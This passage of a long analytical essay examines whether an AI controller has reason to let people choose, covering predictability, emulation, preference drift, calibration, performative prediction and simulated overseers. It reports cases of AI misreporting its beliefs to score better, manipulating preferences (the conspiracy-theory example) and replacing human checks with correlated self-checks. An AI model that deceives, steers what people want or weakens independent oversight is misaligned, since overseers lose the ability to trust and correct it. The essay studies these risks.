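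But a controller doesn't need to forecast Ana's every thought to predict her decision. *Prediction* (2010) describes the air in an office, which contains roughly 10²⁵ molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the room's temperature is still easy to predict because it depends on the molecules' average motion. Ana's answer to the job offer may be more like the temperature. If she has wanted to leave her city for years, a small disturbance in one neuron is unlikely to change her mind.

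Small differences would matter most if she were almost evenly divided. Her answer would then be hard to predict, but it would also be poor evidence of what was good for her. If a stray molecule could tip her from yes to no, her answer would mostly reflect the molecule's effect. The informational reason for letting her choose requires her choice to be good evidence as well as unpredictable.

Small differences can have larger effects over several years. Ana might miss a train, meet a stranger on the platform and come to want a different kind of work. Her next choice of job would then reveal something real about her that nobody could have forecast. Small differences therefore limit forecasts of a whole life more than forecasts of the next decision.

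### Processes with no shortcut

A process is *computationally irreducible* if the fastest way to find out how it ends is to run it step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many complex systems in nature are like this. If people are too, a controller could predict what Ana will do only by working through every step that leads up to it.

An irreducible process may still have features that are easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such features in cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a fixed rule updates every cell according to its own state and its two neighbours'. There are 256 such rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, kept only a summary of each block, and looked for a rule that would predict later summaries from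 earlier ones. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

Rule 146, one of the 240, produces patterns that look random. But if the summary records only whether all three cells in a block are on, the summaries follow a much simpler rule that soon settles into a steady state.

This result does not show that people are predictable in the ways that matter to a controller. Many of the rules for summaries were as complicated as the original rules. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with a proof of irreducibility, and Israeli and Goldenfeld's simple summary of it tracks a single pattern that can never appear after the first step, a case they call trivial. A controller needs a summary it can use to answer its own question, such as whether Ana would be happy in the new city, and it may not find one.

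Irreducibility also doesn't prevent a faster computer from predicting what a person will do. Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that one agent needs only slightly more computing power than another to predict what the other will do. If a controller had an accurate description of Ana's brain and could run every step of her deliberation in a second, it would know her answer before she did.

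### Physical limits on copying a brain

Quantum mechanics may prevent a controller from getting that description. The *no-cloning theorem* states that no physical procedure can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The controller also cannot get the full state by measuring the original, because a measurement reveals only part of the state and destroys the rest.

This limit matters only if human decisions depend on such details. Aaronson describes how a single photon could disturb a few molecules near one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires. That neuron could set off others, until the disturbance changed what the person did. Nobody knows whether this happens, or whether it would take seconds or days. The details would also have to be impossible for a predictor to work out from measurements that don't disturb the brain. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether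 brains meet these conditions, and he is sceptical of his own theory of freedom, which supposes that they do. He also thinks that the brain stores and processes information in non-quantum ways. A scan that missed every quantum detail might therefore still capture Ana's memories and habits.

Ordinary quantum randomness would not stop a controller from calculating the odds. Aaronson is more interested in *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that people have no agreed way to express as a probability. Suppose the system could only narrow the chance of Ana welcoming the job to between 96% and 99%. If she never errs, asking her is worth between 0.2 and 0.8, before subtracting 0.5 for the asking itself. The system therefore can't tell from these figures whether to ask. A cautious system that planned for the worst case in the range would ask her.

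### Cost

Even if perfect emulation is possible, it is worth doing only if it is better than asking Ana. Suppose that, in the same units as before, scanning her brain takes 1,000 and each run of the emulation takes 0.1. Each run saves 0.4 compared with asking her, so it takes 2,500 decisions to make up for the scan, and by then she may have changed. An emulation is worth even less if the system can already easily make forecasts that are right 99% of the time, because correcting the remaining mistakes gains at most 0.2 per decision.

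These figures are invented, and a very capable controller might need few resources to scan people. A high resource requirement is a weaker protection than a law of physics, because the requirement can fall.

### Defying a prediction

A person who hears a prediction about herself can make it false. In the 1960s, Donald MacKay and Michael Scriven developed this observation into what philosophers now call the *paradox of predictability*. Suppose Ana is determined to do the opposite of whatever the system announces. Let *P* be 1 if it announces that she will accept the job and 0 if it announces that she will refuse, and let *A* be what she does, on the same scale. Her rule is

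*A* = 1 − *P*,

but a correct announcement requires *P* = *A*. The only solution is *P* = ½, which is not one of the two possible announcements. More knowledge of Ana does not help, since every available announcement leads her to falsify it. A simple machine that reversed its input would defeat the system in the same way, so the paradox does not depend on anything special about human minds.

The system can avoid the paradox by hiding its prediction from her until she has decided. Aaronson suggests putting it in a sealed envelope that she opens afterwards. The system could even predict her defiance by privately writing down that it would announce "accept" and that she would then refuse. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) likewise argues that the paradox doesn't bear on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

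In Scriven's version, the person has the same information and reasoning power as the predictor, so she works out the prediction without being told it. Ana could not do this against a system that knew far more than she did. Trying to be unpredictable might not help her either. Aaronson wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. People could press the keys in any order, but the program was regularly right about 70% of the time.

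The paradox protects Ana even less against a controller that acts on its prediction. If the controller accepts the job for her, she learns what it predicted only after it has decided. She can protest or try to reverse the decision, but she never gets to make the choice that would have proved the prediction wrong.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecast about a large group can be correct even if everyone hears it and some people react against it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied when this is possible. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains their model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. A correct forecast satisfies *P* = *R*(*P*), where *P* is the published forecast and *R*(*P*) is what happens after people hear it. Such a forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and never jumps when the forecast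 changes slightly (*R* is bounded and continuous).

For example, suppose that 40% of citizens always vote and 40% never do. The other 20% stay at home if the forecast turnout is above some personal limit, because they think their votes will not be needed. If these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, turnout is

0.4 + 0.2(1 − *P*) = 0.6 − 0.2*P*.

A forecast of 0.5 is correct because it produces a turnout of 0.5, whereas a forecast of 0.6 would produce a turnout of only 0.48. The contrarians react to the forecast as Ana does, but at different forecast values, so their combined response is smooth.

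If they all had the same limit of 0.5, turnout would drop from 0.6 to 0.4 as soon as the forecast went above 0.5, and no single forecast would be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by choosing its forecasts partly at random. It could announce 0.50 in half of elections and 0.51 in the other half. Average turnout would be 0.5, almost the same as the average forecast, but the forecast would be wrong in every election.

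Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that are calibrated in this average sense, even without information about how people will react. But such forecasts may contain no useful information. Suppose that each person accepts a job with exactly the probability that the system announces. If it announces 50% for everybody, half accept and the forecast is calibrated, but it doesn't indicate who will accept. If it announces 100%, everybody accepts and every forecast is correct, but the forecasts contain no information about what people wanted before the announcement.

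Public forecasts have other limits. Palacio-Vera notes that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a narrow class of data. Even if a correct forecast exists, an AI might not report it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes an AI that is scored on accuracy and can take account of how its forecast changes the world. Under some scoring rules that normally reward honesty, this AI may do better by misreporting what it believes.

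A controller can often avoid these difficulties by not publishing its forecasts. People's ability to react to forecasts therefore does little to preserve the informational reason for letting them choose, though it could matter a great deal if the controller had to announce its predictions before acting on them.

### What an emulation would settle

Aaronson argues that a perfect predictor of a person would amount to a second copy of that person. Ana could base her decision on anything she liked, such as whether a half-forgotten childhood friend's name had an even number of letters. To predict her reliably, the system would need everything in her mind that she might draw on. Aaronson sees no test that could distinguish such a predictor from another Ana.

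This argument applies only to perfect prediction. Ana is unlikely to choose a job by counting letters, so the system might predict most of her decisions from a much simpler model. But if it has to run an emulation of her to learn her answer, somebody who thinks as she does has considered the offer and decided. The system has then let a person choose, but that person is not Ana, who will be the one to move.

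The emulation would show what Ana would choose if she knew what the copy knew. If the system offered the copy the job but left out what a former employee had told the real Ana about the manager, it could get the wrong answer even from a perfect copy. The system would also have to decide whether to tell the copy that it was a simulation. Telling the copy might change its choice, because the job would not be real, but not telling it would deceive someone who reasons exactly as Ana does.

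The system could know what she would choose without knowing whether the choice was good for her. To find out how she would feel after a year in the new city, it would have to run the emulation for a simulated year, with colleagues and neighbours realistic enough to affect her as real ones would. That might require emulating more people.

Emulations could also supply some of the knowledge that people create by choosing. If a controller ran a society of emulated people and left them free, they might invent ways of living that it had not thought of. The controller would then have an informational reason to leave the emulated people free, but a weaker one to leave Ana free.

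### Whether an emulated person counts morally

*AI Needs Us?* quotes a passage from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata* about what Banks called the simming problem. In the passage, some questions can be answered only by simulating people in such detail that they hope and suffer, and switching off the simulation afterwards amounts to genocide. The essay links this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of *mind crime*, wrongdoing against minds inside a computer.

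Aaronson proposes judging such cases without deciding whether an emulation is conscious. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulated person would be like murder, but deleting one copy while another existed would be at worst like damaging property.

Aaronson's rule covers the loss of a person but not what happens to the copy while it runs. Suppose the emulated Ana spends a miserable year in the new city, and the system then deletes her. Very little has been lost, because the original Ana still exists and the system has kept its records. But if the copy can suffer, the system has spared Ana a bad year by making someone else live through it.

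If emulated people matter morally, a controller that cares about them has a reason to ask Ana instead of running an emulation of her. This reason holds even if the emulation is accurate, and it grows stronger if accuracy requires a mind more like hers. But it does not apply to a controller that is indifferent to people, or to one that can predict her well enough with a model too simple to have experiences. Nobody knows how detailed a model can be before it has experiences.

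### People as a source of information

*AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep humans alive. Its argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. If no program much shorter than a full record of a human life could reproduce that life, an AI could not store a compressed version and discard the original. It would have to keep observing people to learn what they do.

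*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another online essay, extends the argument to AIs with other goals. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips might someday meet a rival AI, and patterns learned from human civilisation might help it win. The essay argues that simulations could not replace people, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the AI already knows. It adds that the AI would interfere with people as little as possible, since interference would contaminate its data.

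Something can be hard to compress without being worth keeping. A long string of random digits is about as hard to compress as anything can be, but nobody learns much from it. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* points out that an AI could keep learning new digits of pi forever, and might use the atoms in people's bodies to build computers to calculate them. The essay's author replies that a superintelligent AI would prefer to study more complex things. That reply assumes the AI would have this preference, and even an AI that did might build something more complex than humanity to study.

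Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares make a more general objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that values symmetry. It might not protect human bodies for their symmetry, because it could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it needed humans, it could clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources. Similarly, farmers need chickens to produce eggs, but they breed them to lay more and often keep them in terrible conditions rather than letting them live freely.

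Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an AI that values truth. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they add that if such an AI wanted varied perspectives, it could design minds that differed from one another far more than people do. They conclude that people will live well under a superintelligence only if it cares about them at least a little.

Their objection is a strong reason to doubt that an AI's general desire for knowledge would protect people. It is weaker if the AI wants to know about people in particular, because the AI could not learn how humans behave from designed minds without first checking those minds against real humans. But a commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues that once the AI has used real people to calibrate its simulations, it may no longer need the people.

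A controller could also study people without leaving them free. The comments on *AI Needs Us?* mention the possibility of thousands of planets where real people live under an artificial sky, like animals in a zoo. To learn how people choose jobs, the controller would have to let some of them choose, but it could control everything else in their lives.

For most purposes, the controller would not need to ask many people. If it asked 10,000 people chosen at random whether they would accept an offer, the share who said yes would usually be within about one percentage point of the share in the whole population. The sample would be nearly as accurate for a population of eight billion as for one million.

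A search for rare discoveries would require more people. If one person in a million would invent something valuable when left free, a group of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including such a person. This is the strongest argument for keeping a large free population as a source of information, and it is close to Hayek's argument for general freedom. But it holds only if the controller values what people discover and can't get the same discoveries with fewer resources by designing other minds.

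### How much imperfection is enough

If Ana never errs, the system should ask her only when its chance of making a mistake, multiplied by the loss from that mistake, exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose a physical limit makes the system wrong about one decision in ten thousand, and asking causes a loss of 0.5. The system should then ask only if a mistake would lose more than 5,000. Even a proof that nobody can predict people perfectly would therefore, by itself, give the system reason to ask about very few choices, those with the most at stake.

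Ana's choice also has to correct the system's errors. Suppose the system forecasts that she will accept a job, but there is a 4% chance that she would refuse. If every refusal would save her from a bad move, letting her choose is worth 0.8. If only a quarter would, and the rest would come from misreading the contract, her choice prevents an expected loss of 0.2 but causes an expected loss of 0.3, because she turns down jobs that she would have welcomed. She is equally hard to predict in both cases, but in the second the system has no informational reason to defer to her, even if asking her takes no time or effort.

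## Keeping a model of someone's preferences accurate as the person changes

A system can predict Ana correctly today and be wrong about her in two years. Even a perfect copy of her would go out of date, because she keeps having experiences the copy doesn't. Before a controller stops asking people what they want, it needs to know how accurate its model is now and how long it will stay that accurate.

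### Why a good model can fail

*Preference drift* occurs when a person's preferences change after someone has modeled them. For example, Ana might refuse every job in another city at thirty because her friends live nearby, then welcome one at thirty-five because most of them have moved away.

The person may also have had no settled preference for the model to capture. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites the psychologist Paul Slovic and others for the view that people partly construct their preferences in the situation where they need them. If Ana has never thought about leaving her city, her answer may depend on whether the employer's letter begins with the salary or the distance. The system might predict her reply to either letter, but if the replies differ, it still has to decide which one to treat as what she wants.

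The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes what she cares about. Having a child is the usual example, and moving abroad might have the same effect on Ana. A system with records of thousands of similar moves might predict her later satisfaction better than she could, but it would be predicting how she would feel once her values had changed.

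Finally, the controller may change her preferences itself, through what it recommends or how it arranges her life.

Asking Ana again works well for drift, but it helps less with the other problems. If she constructs her preference on the spot, the wording of the question partly determines her answer. If the move would transform her, the answer she gives beforehand reflects only the values she has now. And if the controller has already changed what she wants, her answer will reflect that change.

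### How stable preferences are

Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, from 1 to 7. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. For 17.5% of the 470 events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. The share was 46% with a threshold of two points.

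These figures can't be used to tell real change from careless rating, which would produce some large moves on its own. The sample was also unusual, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

A much larger dataset makes the separation, though only for people's appetite for risk. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of it from 579,114 people. They used a model that can be written as

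*r*(*t*) = *R*(1 − *C* + *C s*ᵗ),

where *r*(*t*) is the correlation between answers given *t* years apart. *R* is the reliability of the measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. *C* is the part of that share that can change, and *s* is how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. At *t* = 0 the formula gives *r* = *R*, so if people's answers differ when they repeat a question immediately, the model attributes the difference to error.

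Reliability averaged 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks, 0.60 for questions about how often people did risky things, and only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing between lotteries. It varied by topic, from 0.91 for how much people smoked to 0.18 for how often they took ethical risks. Correlations fell substantially as the interval between measurements grew. Answers about willingness were most stable in middle age. A controller therefore can't use one rate of change for every person and every kind of choice.

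Different measures also correlated weakly with one another, at 0.17 on average. This could be because people construct their preferences when they need them, or because the measures capture different things. Either way, a system that inferred Ana's attitude to a risky career move from her choices in a lottery game would have weak evidence.

A controller that mistakes errors in people's answers for changes in their preferences will ask them too often. Suppose 6% of people answer a yes-or-no question differently when asked again the next day, and 8% do so after a year. If no one's views changed overnight, only about 2% changed during the year. A controller that counted the whole 8% as change would ask more than three times as often as it needed to.

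Some overnight changes are real, however. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) describes a study that measured the patience and risk aversion of 2,266 people daily in 2020. Both changed from day to day, partly in line with COVID-19 hospital admissions. Averages over longer periods hid these changes. A system choosing Ana's dinner should consider how she feels today, but one deciding where she will live should probably give a single bad day little weight.

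### Comparing confidence with real choices

*Calibration* is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. To check its calibration, a system has to leave some real choices to the person and not use them to build its model. Before each choice, it records its prediction and its confidence without telling her, then compares that record with what she decides.

The held-out choices have to come after the data used to build the model, or the test cannot detect drift in the person's preferences. The system also has to pick them at random and include cases where its predictions have high confidence. Suppose a system managing many people's affairs holds out 400 choices this way.

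| Stated confidence | Number of choices | Correct predictions if calibrated | Correct predictions in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 35 | 34 |
| 90% | 150 | 135 | 132 |
| 99% | 200 | 198 | 190 |

The first two rows are close to what a calibrated system would achieve. In the third, the system is 99% confident but right only 95% of the time. This overconfidence reverses the decision about Ana's job offer, because asking is worthwhile at 95% but not at 99%. Until it has a better model, the system should treat its "99%" as 95%.

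Even 200 choices give only a rough estimate of the system's error rate. If it predicts ten of them wrongly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. In Ana's case, asking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below 2.5%. To be reasonably sure that its rate is that low, the system would need about 120 correct predictions in a row. For a rate below 0.5%, it would need about 600.

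Nobody gets 600 job offers, so the system has to combine Ana's job choices with other people's, or with her own smaller decisions. Both can give misleading results. A calibration table for a whole population can look perfect even when the system is overconfident about Ana and underconfident about her neighbour. Wang and colleagues faced a related problem when they took a correction for a model's errors in one group of survey respondents and applied it to another. The correction is valid only if the groups are similar enough and the errors follow the same pattern in both. Likewise, last year's calibration table is valid for Ana now only if she is similar enough to how she was then and the system's errors about her still follow the same pattern.

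### When to ask again

Suppose that Ana has just told the system that she would welcome a move, and the system is 99.5% confident that this is what she wants. Let *h* be the chance that she changes her mind in any one year. After *t* years, its confidence should be

*p*(*t*) = 0.995(1 − *h*)ᵗ.

Asking becomes worthwhile again when *p* falls below 0.975, which happens after

*t* = ln(0.975/0.995) / ln(1 − *h*)

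years. If *h* is 1%, the system should ask again after about two years. If *h* is 5%, it should ask after less than five months. The interval also depends on how much a mistake would lose, as this table shows for a cost of asking of 0.5.

| Loss from a mistake | Confidence below which asking pays | Ask again if *h* is 1% | Ask again if *h* is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | after 10 years | after 2 years |
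| 20 | 0.975 | after 2 years | after 5 months |
| 2,000 | 0.99975 | every time | every time |

The calculation assumes that Ana's view either stays the same or reverses permanently, that she never answers wrongly, and that the system learns nothing about her between questions. It also counts the benefit of each answer for only one decision. If the same answer will guide several decisions, the system should ask sooner.

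The least realistic assumption is probably that Ana is equally likely to change her mind at any time. A new partner or an illness may change more in a week than the previous three years did. If the system starts with a confidence of 0.995, it is worth asking her immediately after any event with more than about a 2% chance of reversing her answer. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the events that shifted preferences moved an average of 2.6 of the six ratings by three points or more. A given rating therefore had roughly an 8% chance of moving that far as part of such a shift. A three-point move doesn't necessarily reverse a decision, but a system that noticed such an event in Ana's life would usually do better to ask her than to wait for the next scheduled date.

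The system should not rely on Ana's own estimate of *h*. Li and colleagues cite work on *projection bias*, people's tendency to overestimate how similar their future tastes will be to their present ones.

### Noticing change without asking

A controller might avoid the schedule by watching Ana's life closely enough to notice when her preferences change. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can do this. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), for example, uses simulated histories in which users gain, change and lose preferences, and the signs of these changes are spread over many conversations.

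Li and colleagues tested 25 models on simulated users, each with six months of conversations with an assistant. During that time, life events changed some users' preferences. The users mentioned the events but didn't say what they now preferred. One user, for instance, liked philosophical discussion until she became a chief executive, and then wanted direct advice. The models had to pick the reply that suited the user's current preferences from five options. Often, one of the other options suited the user's old preferences.

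The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so scores on ordinary questions would probably be higher. On average, accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that had not. When the models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

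A smaller test with two newer models is more relevant to whether asking people helps. The models received only the relevant conversations, so they didn't have to find the evidence themselves, but GPT-6 Astra still scored only 27% and Gemini 4 Argon 58% on 200 questions about changed preferences. Their scores rose by 22 and 11 points with one added sentence in which the user stated the change. People seemed to find the inference easier. When a panel of three saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, at least two of them picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases.

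Future models may well match those annotators. But in the simulation, a language model generated each event together with the preference that followed from it, so each event had one intended answer. A real promotion might make one person want blunter advice and another want more reassurance. If the evidence fits both preferences, even a system that draws inferences perfectly has to ask the person which they want.

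### The feedback lost when choices stop

Once the system starts accepting jobs for Ana, it can observe that she has moved, but not whether she would have refused. The high-confidence row of its calibration table stops receiving entries. The system still collects data from the choices it leaves to her, but those are mostly cases where its confidence was low, and they provide little evidence of its accuracy when its confidence is high.

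When the controller chooses for someone, it also loses the evidence it needs to estimate *h*. If her preferences change, it keeps its old estimate because she makes no new choices that could contradict it. Other people's choices can replace that evidence only if the controller has left those people free to choose.

A controller can recover some of this feedback by occasionally letting people decide when it thinks it knows what they would choose. Suppose it offers a job to 100 people, picked at random from those it is 99% confident would accept, and lets them decide. It should expect one refusal if it is right 99% of the time, and five if it is right only 95% of the time. Three or more refusals would occur about 8% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second.

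With the payoffs from Ana's offer and people who never err, a calibrated system loses only 0.3 per question, or 30 over a sample of 100. A system that is right only 95% of the time gains 50 from the same sample and learns that it should ask everyone else in that group. With thousands of such offers still to come, even a small chance of being that overconfident gives the controller reason to keep sampling.

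### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a random sample can mislead a controller whose predictions affect what people do. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

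Forecasts can also defeat themselves, as the turnout forecasts could. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review that shares the earlier paper's main title, gives traffic forecasts as another example. The forecaster can see that kind of mistake, but a self-fulfilling prediction is harder to catch because it leaves no error in the record. Suppose the system expects Ana to move, so it stops showing her local jobs and tells her friends she is leaving. If she says yes when the system later asks whether she is moving, its prediction will look correct, even though its own actions may have led to her decision.

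Perdomo and colleagues use a simple model of a biased coin to show what happens when a system keeps updating on outcomes that it has influenced. Suppose that 70% of people like Ana would accept a job if the system had no influence on them. Let *F* be the share that it forecasts, and suppose that its forecast raises or lowers the share who accept to

0.7 + 0.2(*F* − 0.5).

If the system forecasts 70%, then 74% accept. After retraining, it forecasts 74%, and 74.8% accept. The forecasts approach 75%, where exactly 75% accept and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*. It is perfectly calibrated, although one person in twenty now accepts only because of the system. Retraining can fail to converge if people respond too strongly to changes in the model.

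A system that takes its own influence into account can reduce its error further. If accuracy is measured by average squared error, the best forecast in this example is about 83%, although only about 77% of people then accept. The forecast is too high, but it pushes more people to accept, so their answers vary less. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.183, even though the controller has learned nothing more about them.

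Influence of this kind isn't always harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. But the review also warns that firms with enough influence over people can use predictive models to steer them towards whatever is most profitable.

### Changing what people want

A controller can also influence the preferences by which people judge its actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a set of reward functions *R*_θ, where θ stands for a person's state of mind. The same action can be good for her in one state and bad in another, and the AI's actions can move her between states.

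In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want them at first, so he values the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer who values each later one at +100. If the AI maximizes the total value, judging each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which an AI can change a person once and permanently. An AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the changed person gives it a higher average reward in the long run.

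Their argument concerns AIs that make people easier to satisfy, but the coin example suggests that a system scored on accuracy has a similar incentive to make people easier to predict. It could study all of Ana's interests, or it could arrange her life so that she keeps only a few. Narrowing her interests might take less data, and her later choices would confirm the system's forecasts.

One might try to prevent this with a rule about which of a person's preferences count. Suppose each year in the new city would be worth −20 to Ana by her current preferences. After a year there, her preferences would change, and each year would be worth +10 by her new ones. Staying at home is worth 0 by either set of preferences.

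| Preferences that count | Value of five years in the new city |
|---|---|
| Ana's when the offer arrives | -100 |
| Ana's in each year, as she then is | 20 |
| Ana's at the end | 50 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. If only Ana's original preferences count, the system may keep her as she is even when she would have changed for good reasons. The same rule can also lead a system to change someone's life against his later wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it once he became one. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

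If the system is scored on Ana's preferences in each year, or only on those at the end, it is rewarded for changing her. A system that looks only one step ahead is less capable and can still gain from influence, as a website does when it attracts clicks with misleading headlines. Under another rule, the system serves the preferences she would have developed without it, but then it can't aim to improve on them, as a good teacher or therapist might. A stricter rule forbids any influence on her preferences, but in most of the paper's examples this leaves the system nothing to do. Designers could also declare one set of preferences correct, but they would have to decide which, and the rule was supposed to settle that.

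The eighth rule allows an action only if every version of Ana that could result would prefer it to having no system. This protects each version of her, but it often rules out everything except inaction. Here it rules out the move because the present Ana objects.

The arithmetic of Bob's case would be the same if the AI were giving a child piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved, yet many people would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that changing the story behind an example can make the influence seem acceptable without changing the mathematics. The problem arises even though they assume that the system knows what each version of the person would want and exactly how its actions would change that person, so better prediction would not remove it. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help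 one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

The re-asking schedule does not solve this problem. If the system moves Ana against her wishes and asks her two years later, she may say she is glad. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a model on people's current preferences may also fail to free them from preferences that an AI has locked in. To detect its own effect on Ana, a controller would need to know how she would have changed without it. It could estimate this by comparing her with similar people it has left alone, which gives it another use for people whose lives it does not manage.

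### Whether sampled choices amount to autonomy

When preferences change slowly, a system could replace most questions with passive observation. It might wait to ask Ana about moving until it notices that her friends are leaving and that she has begun to spend her weekends elsewhere. But these signs are informative only because she still runs much of her own life. Observation is also a poor substitute for asking when she hasn't yet formed the preference. A controller that wanted to serve her therefore has reason to leave her some real choices and avoid influencing them.

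A controller may need very few of a person's choices to keep its model accurate. On the schedule above, Ana would decide about moving once every two years, and a controller that could learn enough from a hundred other people might never ask her. The controller would also choose the time and subject of each question. If Ana suddenly wanted to leave her job, she would have no right to raise the matter herself.

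The controller has some reason to make the sampled choices binding, because people may answer carelessly when nothing depends on what they say. Ana would then really decide in the sampled cases. But a person with autonomy can also decide when everyone already knows what she will choose, and can reopen decisions that others consider settled. Sampling gives her neither power, and the controller has reason to ask her less often as its model improves.

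## Testing whether a simulated overseer is an independent check

A controller may also let people choose because they catch its mistakes. Ana might refuse a flat because the controller has confused her with another tenant, or leave a job that is nothing like its description. A controller that can simulate people might try to get the same protection without letting anyone object, by showing each decision to a simulated overseer and asking whether anything was wrong.

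In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered a man who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, a set of teaching notes, quotes his point that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The man's picture comes only from his memory, so if he remembers the page wrongly, the picture will confirm his mistake. Wittgenstein compared this to buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that a report in it is true.

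If a word is smudged in one copy of a report, another copy can show what it was, but every copy will repeat any false claim in the report. Similarly, if the system has added up Ana's moving expenses wrongly, a simulated overseer that repeats the sum can find the mistake. But if the system wrongly classes the employer as solvent, an overseer that has only the system's information will do the same. Likewise, if the system's model of Ana leaves out her friendships, a simulated Ana built from that model will not complain about losing them.

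### How much a second check adds

A check is *independent* if the mistakes of what it checks do not make its own mistakes more likely. Suppose the controller reviews its own decisions and misses 10% of the errors in them. If a second, independent check also misses 10%, it misses a tenth of what the controller let through, so 1% of errors get past both. In general, if the two miss shares *a* and *b* of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

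*ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

When both miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Errors the second check misses | Correlation with the controller's misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the controller's missed errors that the second check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 4.4% | 56% |
| 30% | 0 | 3% | 70% |

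If a simulated overseer's misses have a correlation of 0.6 with the controller's, an overseer that catches 90% of all errors catches only 36% of the ones the controller misses. Those are the only errors an overseer needs to catch. At that correlation, a human who misses 30% of errors, independently of the controller, leaves fewer undetected than a simulated overseer that misses 10% or even 5%. If the simulated overseer misses 10%, the independent human is the better check whenever the correlation is above about 0.22.

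A general test of the overseer would not reveal the problem. If someone planted 1,000 typical errors, the overseer would find about 90% of them whatever the correlation was.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the programs vote on each result. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

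Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. After the programs had passed 200 test cases, Knight and Leveson ran them on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

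About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so studying at the same university can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to make mistakes in the same places. They also suggest that testing may remove mostly the faults peculiar to one program, leaving the shared ones.

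Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper made limited claims about how widely its result applied, because the experiment covered one fairly small program. Later, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared failures.

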